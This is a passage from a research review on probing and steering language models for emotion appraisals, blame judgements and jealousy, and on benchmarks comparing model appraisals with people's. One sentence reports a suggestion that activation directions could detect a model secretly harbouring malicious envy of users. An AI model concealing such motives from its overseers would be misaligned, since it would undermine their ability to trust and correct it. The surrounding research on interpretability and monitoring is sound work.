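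Yu and colleagues' word-based control counts sequences of three to five characters in the scenario. The probes outperform it across most layers of Llama 8B and the two Qwen models, but not consistently in the two smallest models, where they may be detecting little more than wording.

Even in the larger models, the comparison puts the word-count control at a disadvantage, because the control uses only the scenario, while the model also receives the question, which identifies the person it is about. The text about the artillery strike is the same whether the question concerns the general or the soldier, so the control has to make the same prediction for both. If only one of them has a duty to protect the workers, the control must be wrong about one of them. A fairer control would count only words in the sentences about the person in the question. Yu and colleagues wrote a keyword program that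 picks out such sentences, but they used it to predict responsibility and blame, not as a control for the probes.

The high score for obligation is thus good evidence that the larger models encode who has which role, but weaker evidence that they represent duty. One could test this with scenarios in which the person with the duty has the lower rank, such as a junior safety officer who is obliged to stop a senior colleague. A probe that had learned rank would wrongly pick the senior colleague as the one with the obligation.

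### Pushing the judgement up and down

Yu and colleagues also steered the models. Like Tak and colleagues, they first removed from each direction what it shared with the others. They then added the direction to the activation just before the answer word and checked whether the answer changed as the theories predict. Blame should rise and fall with intention, foreknowledge and control.

If the model had answered "medium", a push towards more intention had to raise the answer and a push towards less intention had to lower it. An unchanged answer counted as a failure. The direction passed the test only if it succeeded on significantly more than half of the questions in each of three comparisons: with the original answer, with a random direction of the same size, and with a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

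Five models, five dimensions and two kinds of judgement (responsibility and blame) give 50 settings at each depth. Of these, 33 passed at 60% depth, but only six at 20% and nine at the last layer. Intention and obligation passed in all five models for both judgements at 60% and 80% depth. The other three dimensions passed in 13 of their 30 settings at 60% depth. Controllability passed least often, and only at isolated layers.

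A direction can fail this test and still have an effect. With almost 3,900 questions about responsibility, a direction must move about 52% of the answers correctly to pass. One that moved 45% would fail, even if random directions moved hardly any. The push also had the same strength in every model and layer, although activations differ in size. This may partly explain why models differed and why few directions passed at the last layer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends setting the strength as a fraction of the activation's size instead.

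The passes are harder to interpret. The researchers took the directions from the moment just before the model answers, and people who act deliberately tend to be blamed more. A probe for intention could therefore partly learn to detect that the model is about to write "high". Adding the probe's direction would then make the model write "high", regardless of how the model represents the person's intentions.

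Steering can favour an answer's letter over its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which, for example, option C meant "expected". They then reassigned the letters to different meanings. On average, steering favoured the original letter more than the original meaning under all five new assignments, mainly in later layers. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length accounted for 96.3% of this effect. On another dataset about social norms, however, steering followed the meaning.

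Yu and colleagues' models answered with words instead of letters, but one could run a similar check by asking how far the soldier should be *excused*. A direction for intention should lower that answer, and a direction for the word "high" should raise it.

Results from the smallest models make this concern more serious. When Llama 1B and DeepSeek 1.5B reasoned step by step about blame, their ranking of the people in a scenario had an average correlation of only about 0.01 with the psychologists' ranking. Pushing along the intention direction still moved their answers as the theories predict. A direction can evidently control a model's answer even when the model's ordinary judgements hardly match people's.

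A second experiment provides better evidence. Yu and colleagues made the change at the end of the prompt and let the model write its reasoning before answering, so the change couldn't determine the answer simply by selecting the next word. Some effects remained, particularly in the Llama models, but they were inconsistent across dimensions and layers. The dimensions therefore probably influence some models' judgements, though less reliably than the main experiment suggests.

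The push might also make the person's conduct seem worse overall. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) compared moral judgements with judgements of prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and with descriptions in which nobody's conduct was at issue. In all 14 models studied, adding a single direction at the last position shifted every kind of judgement. A direction for intention that contained some of this broad "good or bad" signal would raise blame too. Yu and colleagues could test for this by pushing along the intention direction while asking whether the general's plan was clever.

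A comparison with random directions can show that the chosen direction matters, but not which concept it carries. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the real directions had an average effect of 0.124 and the random ones almost none. That is typical, because random directions are nearly at right angles to anything meaningful. But random directions sometimes do have an effect. The one in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) changed the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, so it is safer to try several.

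A direction built from randomised labels has the opposite weakness, because it may overlap heavily with the real direction. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built controls by randomly reversing the example pairs used to build a steering direction. A quarter of these controls still had a cosine above 0.5 with the original direction, and the most similar ones had the largest effects. Yu and colleagues' shuffled probes work differently, so they could overlap less with the real directions. Reporting the cosines would show how much they overlap.

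### Why control might come last

Control by circumstances also ranked low in the study of online reviews, but base rates can't explain this result. It is more likely that people's idea of control overlaps with their idea of knowledge. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments in which people judged someone who knew about a risk to be more of a cause than someone who did the same thing without knowing about it. Participants could also imagine more ways the person who knew might have prevented the outcome. In Mark Alicke's theory of blame, which *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) summarises, anticipating the consequences is part of one of three kinds of control.

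Yu and colleagues define control as practical capacity only, then remove from the control direction whatever it shares with foreknowledge. If control matters for blame because of that overlap, they have removed the part of the direction most likely to affect judgements of blame.

Their test also can't detect the fork that Malle and colleagues describe, because it pools all the questions. The fork implies that a push towards obligation should raise blame most when the harm was unintended. Separating the questions by intent would require a label for whether the person wanted the harm, but the labels record only whether the action was deliberate.

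### Jealousy, with the day of the week as a placebo

Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied the jealousy people feel when someone outdoes them. They use "jealousy" and "envy" interchangeably and exclude romantic jealousy. They took two main factors from the psychological literature: the other person's superiority, and how relevant the domain is to one's self-image. For example, someone who cares about being a good singer should feel more jealous of a better singer than someone who only sang for a bet.

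The experiment also varied a factor that should not affect jealousy: whether the event happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If the "weekday" direction had affected jealousy as much as the others, this would have meant that the method produced false effects.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 200 pairs of short texts for jealousy and for each of the three factors. Within a pair, only one thing was supposed to differ. In one pair about superiority, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next contestant either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. The direction for a factor is the average difference between the activations for the two texts:

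$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{x}_i^{+} - \mathbf{x}_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{+}$ is the activation for the text with more of the factor, and $\mathbf{x}_i^{-}$ is the activation for the other text in the pair. Shou and Guan checked on held-out pairs whether the text with more of the factor lay further along the direction. It did in nearly 100% of the pairs in the middle-to-late layers of all eight models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

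That figure overstates how well the models do. The test only requires identifying which of two almost identical texts has more of the factor, which is easier than labelling a single text. Shou and Guan had also discarded every pair on which the model's answer disagreed with the human-checked label. The result therefore shows that a model's activations separate the cases that the model already judges correctly.

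### Regression and steering

Gemini then wrote stories that combined the factors. In one, you have dreamed for four years of becoming your college baseball team's best pitcher, and on a Tuesday the coach leaves you on the bench and gives the position to your teammate Mike. In another, you joined only for the course credits, it is Thursday, and Mike didn't make the team either.

Shou and Guan measured how far each story's activation lay along the jealousy direction and along the three factor directions, after removing from each factor direction what it shared with the other two. Then they predicted the jealousy reading from the other readings:

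$$s_{\text{jealousy}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_S\,s_{\text{superiority}} + \beta_R\,s_{\text{relevance}} + \beta_W\,s_{\text{weekday}}$$

Superiority and relevance had clearly positive weights, and the weight for the weekday was close to zero. In the later layers of all eight models, the equation explained most of the variation in the jealousy readings. The weight of relevance grew relative to that of superiority from layer to layer, and by the last layer it was larger or nearly as large.

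Shou and Guan conclude that the models represent jealousy as a weighted sum of its factors. But all the readings come from the same activation, and apart from their topics the stories vary systematically in only three ways. Almost any reading that responds to the stories would therefore depend on superiority or relevance, and a weighted sum of the same factors might fit readings from a disappointment direction just as well.

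The steering results are more informative. Pushing activations towards superiority or relevance raised the models' jealousy scores for low-jealousy stories, and pushing them away lowered the scores for high-jealousy stories. Pushing along the weekday direction had little effect. The effects were most stable in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma 12B, removing the reading for a factor also lowered the score. The steering strength was 15 in Llama and Qwen and 3,000 in Gemma, whose activations are much larger, so effect sizes aren't comparable across model families.

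The weekday is a better control than a random direction in one respect, because it went through the same procedure as the real factors. But it has nothing to do with feelings, so it can't show that the effects are specific to jealousy. Both real factors may simply make the story more unpleasant. For example, losing your dream position is worse than losing something you never wanted. A stricter placebo would make the failure more unpleasant without involving a rival, for instance by having the pitcher benched because of an injury. If pushing along that direction also raised jealousy, the model would be responding to unpleasantness in general.

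Shou and Guan suggest that developers could use such directions to detect whether a model is "secretly harboring malicious envy" of users or other AI systems. Their experiments don't test this, since the models only judged jealousy in stories. *neuralFOMO* (2025) comes closer by adapting envy questionnaires to see how models respond when they are outdone themselves. It is an open question whether a jealousy direction found using stories would predict such responses.

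### Does relevance multiply jealousy?

According to Shou and Guan, jealousy arises only when a rival is superior, however much the domain matters. When there is a superior rival, jealousy increases with the domain's relevance. They see this pattern in both people and the models.

It is an attractive idea, but their regression can't test it, because it only adds the factors together. Multiplication means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Their own scoring rule has this property. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gives each story a jealousy score as follows:

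| Rival superior? | Domain relevant? | Score under the rule | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5 | 4.25 |
| yes | no | 2 | 2.75 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1.75 |
| no | no | 1 | 0.25 |

Relevance adds 3 points if the rival is superior and nothing otherwise. With $S$ and $R$ equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the rule is exactly $1 + S + 3SR$. The last column shows the best that an equation without the product $SR$ can do, which is $0.25 + 2.5S + 1.5R$. Its predictions miss by 0.75 each time, so the squared errors add up to 2.25. Always guessing the average score, 2.25, would give squared errors of 10.75. The additive equation therefore explains

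$$1 - \frac{2.25}{10.75} \approx 0.79$$

or 79% of the variation in scores that follow a switch-and-amplifier rule by construction. A good additive fit is compatible with multiplication, but it is no evidence for it. Truly additive scores would fit even better.

The weights don't support the claim either. In the additive equation for the rule, superiority has a larger weight than relevance (2.5 against 1.5) because it matters in more of the stories. If the models followed the rule, one would expect superiority to have the larger weight in their regression too. But in the last layers, relevance has caught up with superiority or overtaken it. Shou and Guan interpret the growing weight of relevance as the amplifier (relevance) taking over from the switch (superiority), but the order of layers in a model needn't match the order of steps in an emotion.

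The steering results don't clearly fit the rule either. If a push completely switches a factor on, and the low-jealousy stories are divided equally among the last three rows of the table, switching on superiority would raise the score by 0, 4 and 1 points respectively, an average of 1.67. Switching on relevance would raise it by 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1. Superiority should therefore be better at raising jealousy, but Shou and Guan found that relevance was slightly better. They also found that superiority was slightly better at lowering jealousy, which does fit, since removing superiority takes the score from 5 to 1 and removing relevance only takes it to 2. They count both differences as support for their account, but only the second agrees with their rule, and both are small.

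The evidence about people is mixed too. Shou and Guan cite a study by Takahashi and colleagues in which envy averaged 1.0 for a rival who wasn't superior, 2.1 for a superior rival in an irrelevant domain and 4.0 for a superior rival in a relevant one. These three averages don't show whether relevance and superiority add or multiply. That depends on a fourth average, for a rival who wasn't superior in a relevant domain, which would be 2.9 if relevance always added 1.9 points and about 1.0 if it only amplified the effect of superiority. An experiment by Salovey and Rodin, which Shou and Guan also cite, did combine the factors and found that relevance made a difference mainly when the rival had done better. That design can separate the two possibilities, but the experiment tested people rather than language models.

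Shou and Guan already have what they need to test whether relevance affects the models' jealousy scores only when the rival is superior. They could add the product term to their regression, or simply compare the average jealousy score for the four kinds of story. They could also push the models towards relevance, using only stories where the rival also fails. If relevance matters only when the rival is superior, this should not change the jealousy score.

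### What designed scenarios gain and lose

The main advantage of a designed scenario is that the text contains the relevant fact, which the buyers' accounts of their purchases may have left out. If a probe fails on foreknowledge in the artillery strike, the cause isn't missing information, because the text includes who knew about the workers. Designers can also combine factors that rarely occur together in life and add a placebo, which is hard to do with a collection of memories.

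But the researchers' theory limits what these studies can find. In Shou and Guan's combined stories, the jealousy scores came from the rule. People checked the stories for errors but didn't rate the jealousy, so a high correlation between a model's readings and these scores shows agreement with the rule, not with people's feelings. Yu and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point, because psychologists who couldn't see the dimension labels judged responsibility and blame. Both studies can miss any factor that their designers didn't think of. Ratings of real events can differ from what researchers expect. For example, sadness depended less on blaming circumstances than Ellsworth and Smith had expected.

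Designed texts also tend to be unusually explicit. A real bench player might complain about the coach for a page without saying that pitching was his "biggest dream". Using a language model to write the stories could make this worse, since it may repeat the same few phrases whenever it has to convey relevance. Shou and Guan report no word-count control, so it is unclear how well these phrases alone would distinguish the stories. Discarding texts that the model judges differently than intended makes the rest even easier to classify.

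Yu and colleagues' Reddit stories describe real events, but a language model edited them under instructions to keep what each person did and knew. Training the probes on the constructed scenarios and testing them on these stories would show whether a direction for obligation, for example, still works when nobody has written the duty into the plot. But Yu and colleagues trained separate probes for the two collections.

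## Whether models' answers match people's appraisals

A probe estimates an appraisal from a model's activations, but a researcher can also ask the model directly. For example, they can show it the account of the laptop that failed after a month, ask it to rate how fair the situation was from 1 to 7, and compare its rating with the writer's.

On tests like this, the best recent models match the writers' own appraisals about as closely as human readers do. The usual error measure favors cautious answers, though, which makes this result less impressive. Models are also consistently weak in some areas, mainly judging control and reflecting how much people differ.

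### From ChatGPT to CAREBench

*Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Torshizi and Marsella, 2023) tested language models with a questionnaire about stress and coping. The models' appraisals and ways of coping changed over time much as people's do. But their answers did not differ along key appraisal dimensions in the way that theory and data from people predict.

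In the same year, Zhan and colleagues had two linguistics students rate 241 Reddit posts about the pandemic on 24 appraisal dimensions, from 1 to 9 or "not mentioned". ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, did best of the six models they tested. Its ratings differed from the students' by 1.69 points on average, slightly less than the 1.73 points between the two students on the 40 posts both had rated. But its ratings correlated less with the students' (.39) than the students' ratings did with each other (.50).

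The weaker models show even more clearly that error and correlation can rank models differently. Alpaca 7B had a smaller average error than FLAN-T5 (2.35 points against 3.27), but FLAN-T5's ratings correlated better with the students' (.23 against .08). On some dimensions Alpaca gave nearly every post the same rating, so a model can evidently keep its error fairly small without distinguishing between situations.

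Zhan and colleagues dropped fairness from their main analysis because about 80% of its labels were "not mentioned". They also had no ratings from the people who wrote the posts, so they could only compare models' answers with other readers' ratings.

*CAREBench* (2026) contains ratings from people who experienced an event and from people who only read about it. People in the United Kingdom and the United States wrote 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, with help from a chatbot that asked questions and assembled their answers. Each writer then explained how they had evaluated the event, rated 22 statements from 1 to 5, and picked any number of emotions from ten positive and ten negative groups. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read only the story and did the same tasks, trying to answer as the writer would.

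The statements fall under relevance, certainty, congruence (another name for goal conduciveness), control and accountability. Fairness is a single statement under accountability.

The researchers tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B, PsyLLM (further trained on counselling dialogues) and EmoLLaMA (further trained on emotion data). The table shows the models' errors on nine of the 22 statements, measured against the writers' ratings. An error of 0 means perfect agreement, and an error of 1 would mean the model was off by the full width of the scale every time.

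| Statement | Readers | Claude | GPT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: matters to me | 0.217 | 0.182 | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| Relevance: relates to my goals and plans | 0.442 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Conduciveness: is a good situation | 0.315 | 0.275 | 0.262 | 0.344 |
| Certainty: clear what is going on | 0.361 | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.274 |
| Certainty: know what will come next | 0.407 | 0.396 | 0.404 | 0.380 |
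| Control: is under my control | 0.409 | 0.353 | 0.352 | 0.383 |
| Accountability: I am responsible | 0.389 | 0.323 | 0.341 | 0.462 |
| Accountability: someone else is responsible | 0.402 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.454 |
| Fairness: is fair and deserved | 0.355 | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.351 |
| Average of all 22 statements | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 0.395 |

Claude had a smaller error than the readers on 20 of the 22 statements, and GPT did on 18. GPT had a larger error than the readers on three: whether the situation took effort, whether someone else was responsible, and whether somebody had caused it intentionally. PsyLLM had the smallest average error (0.349), while Qwen (0.430) and EmoLLaMA (0.443) had larger average errors than the readers.

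The researchers conclude that models have the most trouble with accountability, control and certainty, and do relatively well on relevance. They note that children also seem to grasp relevance and conduciveness before control and accountability. But the good result for relevance comes largely from the statement "This situation matters to me". Most writers agreed with it because the researchers had asked them for an emotionally significant event, so a model that always agreed would have a small error on it. Claude's error was largest on the statement about whether the event related to the writer's goals and plans. The adult readers also found that statement hard, so the accounts may contain little about the writer's plans.

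### How a cautious guess can beat a reader

Suppose the writers used all five answers to a statement equally often. Someone who answered 3 every time, without reading a single account, would have a root mean square error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4+1+0+1+4}{5}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41 \text{ points}$$

Dividing this error by the width of the scale, 4 points, gives 0.354. If *CAREBench* normalised its errors in this usual way, the constant answer would have a lower error than the readers' average of 0.389 and do about as well as Claude. The example is plausible because *CAREBench* describes the ratings of most statements as fairly balanced, but its tables do not include a constant answer.

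The readers can lose to a constant answer even if they understand the accounts quite well. If their ratings have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the writers' ratings, and correlate with them at $r$, their error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Always guessing the average gives an error of $\sigma$, so the readers do better only if $r$ is above 0.5. With a correlation of 0.4, their error is about 1.10$\sigma$. A model with the same correlation can reduce its error to $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 0.92$\sigma$, by moving its ratings towards the average by the right amount. Its lower error would come only from giving less extreme ratings, but could be mistaken for a better understanding of the writers.

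Correlations for each statement would show which models distinguish one account from another. Averaging the five readers' ratings would also make the human comparison fairer, because a single reader's rating is noisier than an average.

Even without these figures, some of the results are clearly bad. Always answering 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") can't produce an error above 0.5, because the middle of the scale is never more than two points from the right answer. Llama's error was 0.567 on whether someone else could handle the situation, and Qwen's was 0.549 on whether someone else was responsible, so both models would have done better on those questions by answering 3 every time.

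### Control, responsibility and fairness

Models also judged control poorly in *Aware Yet Biased* (Tak, Gratch and Scherer, 2025), which tested GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 on 5,636 accounts of emotional experiences by English, French and German speakers. According to the summary in Tak's *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (2025), the models' appraisals generally agreed well with the writers' own, and prompting in English worked just as well for French and German accounts. But the models were close to random on control and power, meaning how far people felt able to influence or cope with a situation. They also often misjudged shame, fear and irritation, although they recognised joy and anger well.

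The newer models in *CAREBench* had smaller errors than readers when judging whether the situation was under the writer's control. This may not be progress, because their errors were about 0.35, and giving the same answer every time would produce about the same error if the ratings were evenly spread.

In a second study, Tak, Gratch and Scherer used a collection designed to reveal individual differences in appraisal. Both models rated situations like someone who is agreeable and emotionally competent but has little power, low satisfaction with life and little confidence in their own abilities. Adding personality information to the prompt reduced this bias somewhat, but inconsistently and differently for the two models.

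Unlike random answers, answers with a bias like this can still correlate with people's ratings. If a model rated everybody's control exactly one point too low, the correlation would be perfect. A linear probe would correct the bias, because training fits the constant $b$ to the human ratings. A model's answers about control could therefore be too low even though a probe on its activations predicts people's ratings well.

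Models also seem to rely more on fairness than on accountability when they infer emotions. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, tested this with short scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people separately decide whether to cooperate. The scenarios varied the outcome, how fair it was and who was accountable. The emotions the models inferred depended mainly on the outcome and its fairness, and little on accountability. The study took its correct answers from appraisal theory, so it doesn't show how people would have judged the same scenarios.

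CoRE, the benchmark in *Too Categorical to be Human*, gives this some support. For an earlier version, the researchers had six models rate 274 everyday scenarios on 17 dimensions, using questions from Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study. They then tried to predict each scenario's intended emotion from the ratings. Unfairness was almost the only predictor of anger, whereas Smith and Ellsworth found that other people's responsibility and control also mattered. The models associated guilt and shame with one's own responsibility, as people do. They associated pride with high effort, although people tend to associate it with low effort. The models also gave anger and contempt clearly different ratings, while people's ratings of the two are similar.

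These results need some caution, because a regression shows which ratings help to separate the emotions, which can differ from what the model treats as important. For example, pleasantness did not help to predict happiness, but the models may still have rated happy scenarios as pleasant. Pride and hope are pleasant too, so a high pleasantness rating does little to single out happiness. Similarly, if most of the unfair scenarios were somebody else's fault, the regression could give nearly all the weight to unfairness even if the models had judged responsibility correctly.

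The researchers concluded that the models' appraisal reasoning was "fragile and uneven". How well the ratings predicted the emotions depended heavily on the model and the emotion. Challenge was the easiest emotion to predict and frustration the hardest on average, and Llama 3's ratings predicted disgust especially poorly.

### People differ more than models do

If five readers rate the fairness of the shop's behaviour as 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 out of 5, a model that always answers 3 matches their average exactly, but its answers don't show that most of the readers hold strong and opposite views.

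*CAREBench* tested whether models can reproduce such disagreement by drawing repeated answers from the four open models and comparing the spread of those answers with the spread of the five readers' ratings. In one test, a model succeeded on an account if the statement on which its answers varied most was also the one on which the readers disagreed most. Random guessing would succeed 1 time in 22, or 4.5%. Qwen succeeded on 5.4% of accounts and Llama on 4.6%.

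Telling the models to answer as people with particular demographics and personality traits had little consistent effect. Giving them written reasoning about the appraisals helped somewhat more, but raised Qwen's figure only to 6.8% and Llama's to 6.4%. Even a second group of five readers would often disagree most about a different statement, because five ratings give only a rough estimate of disagreement. The table omits Claude and GPT and doesn't show how well a second group would do, so it's hard to say how far the models fall short of what is achievable.

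The current version of CoRE instead looks at how much appraisals differ between situations that cause the same emotion. Forgetting a friend's birthday and breaking a borrowed camera may both cause guilt, but a person could feel much more in control of one than of the other. CoRE compares the ratings of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with those of 72 people in the United States, who each rated 30 of the 270 scenarios.

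The models' ratings for situations with the same emotion were more alike than people's, and their ratings for different emotions were further apart. Different models also agreed more closely on the typical appraisals of an emotion than different groups of people did. In the Olmo 3 7B family, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, this pattern appeared before the final stages that turn a model into an assistant.

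Part of the difference may come from noise in the human ratings. Each scenario had only about 3.7 ratings per dimension, and their average had a reliability of 0.44. Roughly 56% of the variation in these averages therefore came from differences among raters or from error, rather than from consistent differences between scenarios. This noise makes people's ratings for a single emotion look more diverse.

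The prompt might also have encouraged the models to give textbook answers. It described a situation and then named the emotion, for instance by adding "and you felt guilt". A model could base its answer on what guilt is usually like and make little use of the situation. The researchers therefore tried prompts without the emotion's name. The ratings changed, but they still did not vary as people's did.

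Asking the models to take on a persona did not make their answers match people's either. In the earlier version, telling them they were from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan made no statistically detectable difference. Assigning them a personality had more effect. For example, models told to be agreeable, conscientious or extraverted reported that they had more control over events and understood them better.

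### Naming an emotion without its appraisals

In *CAREBench*, Claude and GPT were better than human readers at naming the writers' negative emotions but worse at naming their positive ones. For negative emotions, Claude and GPT had F1 scores per account of 0.64 and 0.63, against 0.56 for the readers. For positive emotions, they scored 0.49 and 0.56, against 0.62 for the readers.

A model that names the correct emotion has not necessarily evaluated the event as the writer did. It could have learned that dead pets go with sadness and cancelled holidays with anger, without working out who was responsible or what anyone could have done.

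To test this, the researchers selected cases in which the writer and a reader had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint. They gave the model the reader's explanation of the appraisals instead of the writer's and checked whether its answers changed in the same direction as the people's. The emotion names changed most when the swap concerned relevance or conduciveness. These appraisals are the most informative about whether an event matters and is good or bad, but they are less useful for distinguishing anger from guilt.

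Llama and PsyLLM also named negative emotions better than the readers did, with scores of 0.60 and 0.59, and EmoLLaMA scored only slightly below the readers. Yet all three responded less to the swaps than Claude, GPT and Qwen did. How well a model names these emotions is therefore a poor guide to whether it takes account of a change in the appraisals.

However, the swaps can't isolate one appraisal. A reader who disagrees with the writer about relevance may also disagree about responsibility, and an explanation can mention feelings outright. Some of the models' responses could come from these differences.

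Asking the models to write out the appraisals first did not help either. When the researchers added each model's own explanations to the accounts, GPT's score for negative emotions fell by 0.10 and Claude's fell by 0.06. The models tended to exaggerate. For example, one writer who had watched his basketball team lose on television said that he had no control because he was at home, but Claude described him as feeling "completely powerless and frustrated". If the models normally inferred emotions from good appraisals, writing the appraisals down probably would not make their answers worse.

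Bommana and colleagues made it harder to guess an emotion from the event alone. Each of the 1,000 scenes in their benchmark, CHIARO, describes one event that causes a positive emotion in one person and a negative emotion in another. In one scene, a wedge jams a bedroom door shut. The daughter inside is relieved that it will stay closed, but her mother in the hallway is afraid because she thinks someone is forcing the door. A model that only associates jammed doors with fear would misidentify the daughter's emotion.

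The scenes don't name emotions, and for each person the model chooses from five positive or five negative ones. GPT-5.5 did best of seven models, with an average F1 of 67.3 out of 100 across the ten emotions. The two human annotators scored 93.0, but this overstates their lead, because they wrote the answer key themselves after discussing their disagreements. Before that discussion, they agreed on 83.9% of the positive emotions and 88.5% of the negative ones, which still suggests a sizeable gap between GPT-5.5 and people.

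Most of GPT-5.5's mistakes concerned positive emotions. It identified only 20% of the cases of joy and 36% of those of gratitude, and it labelled most of the rest as relief. It could have confused gratitude with relief because it missed who had helped, which would be a failure to judge accountability, or because it identified who had helped but still chose relief as the better description. CHIARO collects only emotion names, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

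The older, specialised emotion classifiers show more clearly that a good score can depend on the kind of test. One of them, ModernBERT-large, scored 79.6 using CHIARO's ten emotions on texts like those it was trained on, but only 29.0 on CHIARO itself. Bommana and colleagues attribute the drop to having to decide which person feels what, because the classifier had learned to detect emotion expressed in a text but had never had to assign it to one of two people.

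In their probing study, Tak and colleagues kept only texts on which Llama 1B had named the writer's emotion correctly, but the model's appraisals may still have differed from the writer's. If Llama 1B would have rated the writer's responsibility quite differently, a probe trained to predict the writer's rating could work well without reflecting the rating the model would give. Asking the model to rate the same texts would have shown how often the two ratings differed.

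### Answers and activations in the same model

No published study appears to compare how well a probe recovers an appraisal with how well the same model rates that appraisal when asked. Tak and colleagues probed for appraisals but asked the models only for emotions. Yu and colleagues probed for dimensions such as foreknowledge but compared the models' answers with people's only on responsibility and blame. Shou and Guan had their models judge the texts for each factor of jealousy but discarded the pairs that the models got wrong, so they couldn't compare probes with answers on those harder cases.

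The study of trust in online reviews did make this comparison, but for trustworthiness rather than an appraisal. The best probe on Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than the model's answers, so the model's activations probably contained information about trust that it did not use well when answering.

*CAREBench* also tested the same Llama model, so the two studies can be roughly compared on accountability. In the reviews, one's own accountability was among the appraisals with the highest probe scores. But when *CAREBench* asked Llama how responsible the writers felt, its error was 0.462, well above the readers' 0.389. Llama may encode responsibility better than it reports it, as seems to be the case for trust. But the two studies used different texts, and the probe scores favoured appraisals with many "yes" labels, so the contrast could also have nothing to do with the model.

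*CAREBench* leaves the study of activations to future work, but its accounts and the writers' and readers' ratings are public, and anyone can download Llama and Qwen. Probing these two models on the same accounts would show, for each appraisal, whether a probe predicts the writer's rating better than the model's own answer does. The comparison should use correlations. A probe trained to minimise squared error tends to keep its ratings near the average, so comparing errors alone would unfairly favour it.

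## Why some constructs are easier to read than others

Base rates may explain much of the ranking of appraisals in the study of online reviews, but probably not all of it, since goal relevance and fairness still scored well above control by circumstances in the rough check with older models. In the study of blame, where base rates can't inflate the scores, probes read intention and obligation more reliably than controllability.

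At least five explanations could account for such differences. Models may best encode whatever helps them predict human text. Writers may state some appraisals outright and leave others for the reader to infer. A probe for fairness, for example, may be detecting pleasantness instead. Some ratings may be too noisy for any probe to predict well. Finally, the prompt may make some appraisals more prominent. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and several predict similar rankings, so telling them apart requires specific controls.

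### What helps predict the next word

A model given the text "the shop refused to replace my laptop, so I" will predict the next words better if its activations represent that the writer feels wronged. Training rewards anything that improves such predictions, so a model should come to encode the evaluations that most affect what people write. These may well be the evaluations people care about most.

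Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer a reason why a linear probe could read this information. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Attention heads also pass information on through fixed matrices. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature the model reads out this way must occupy the same subspace in every text. The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, which cover only features that a weighted sum can recover.

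Their small experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer model on division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear network in place of its final matrix. The model got about 95% of the validation problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. So a model can use information that a linear probe mostly misses. An appraisal that a language model uses only in its nonlinear feed-forward networks could be hard to read for the same reason.

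The best evidence that text prediction alone produces readable structure concerns valence. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 before and after instruction tuning. The main axis of variation in the models' emotion representations correlated with people's valence ratings at .71 to .72 before tuning and .76 to .78 after it. Most of the correlation was therefore present before instruction tuning.

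The evidence on appraisals is thinner, and some of it suggests that models don't encode the core appraisals best. The core appraisals that most theorists accept include control and accountability but not fairness. Yet in the reviews, fairness ranked near the top and control by circumstances near the bottom.

A researcher could test this directly by putting a writer's fairness rating before their account and measuring how much better the model then predicts the words. The training loss for a word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. If the rating raises $p$ from 0.10 to 0.12, the loss falls by $\ln(0.12/0.10) \approx 0.18$. The researcher would repeat this with another writer's rating, to subtract the effect of merely adding a sentence, and then test every other appraisal the same way. The appraisals that lower the loss most should be the most readable. However, this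 result could also arise because writers state some appraisals outright, which would make those appraisals both easier to read and more helpful for predicting the words.

### What the text states outright

People tend to name whoever they are complaining about. They less often write that circumstances beyond anyone's control determined the outcome. If wording explains why some constructs are easier to read than others, the easier ones should be those that simple word counts can also predict, and they should become readable in the network's early layers.

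Valence fits this pattern well. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for valence and arousal and tested them on 44,728 single words that people had rated. Readings along the valence direction correlated with the ratings at .71, which accounts for about 50% of the variation. Readings along the arousal direction correlated at only .23, or about 5% of the variation. Sun and colleagues explain the difference by saying that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word can't supply.

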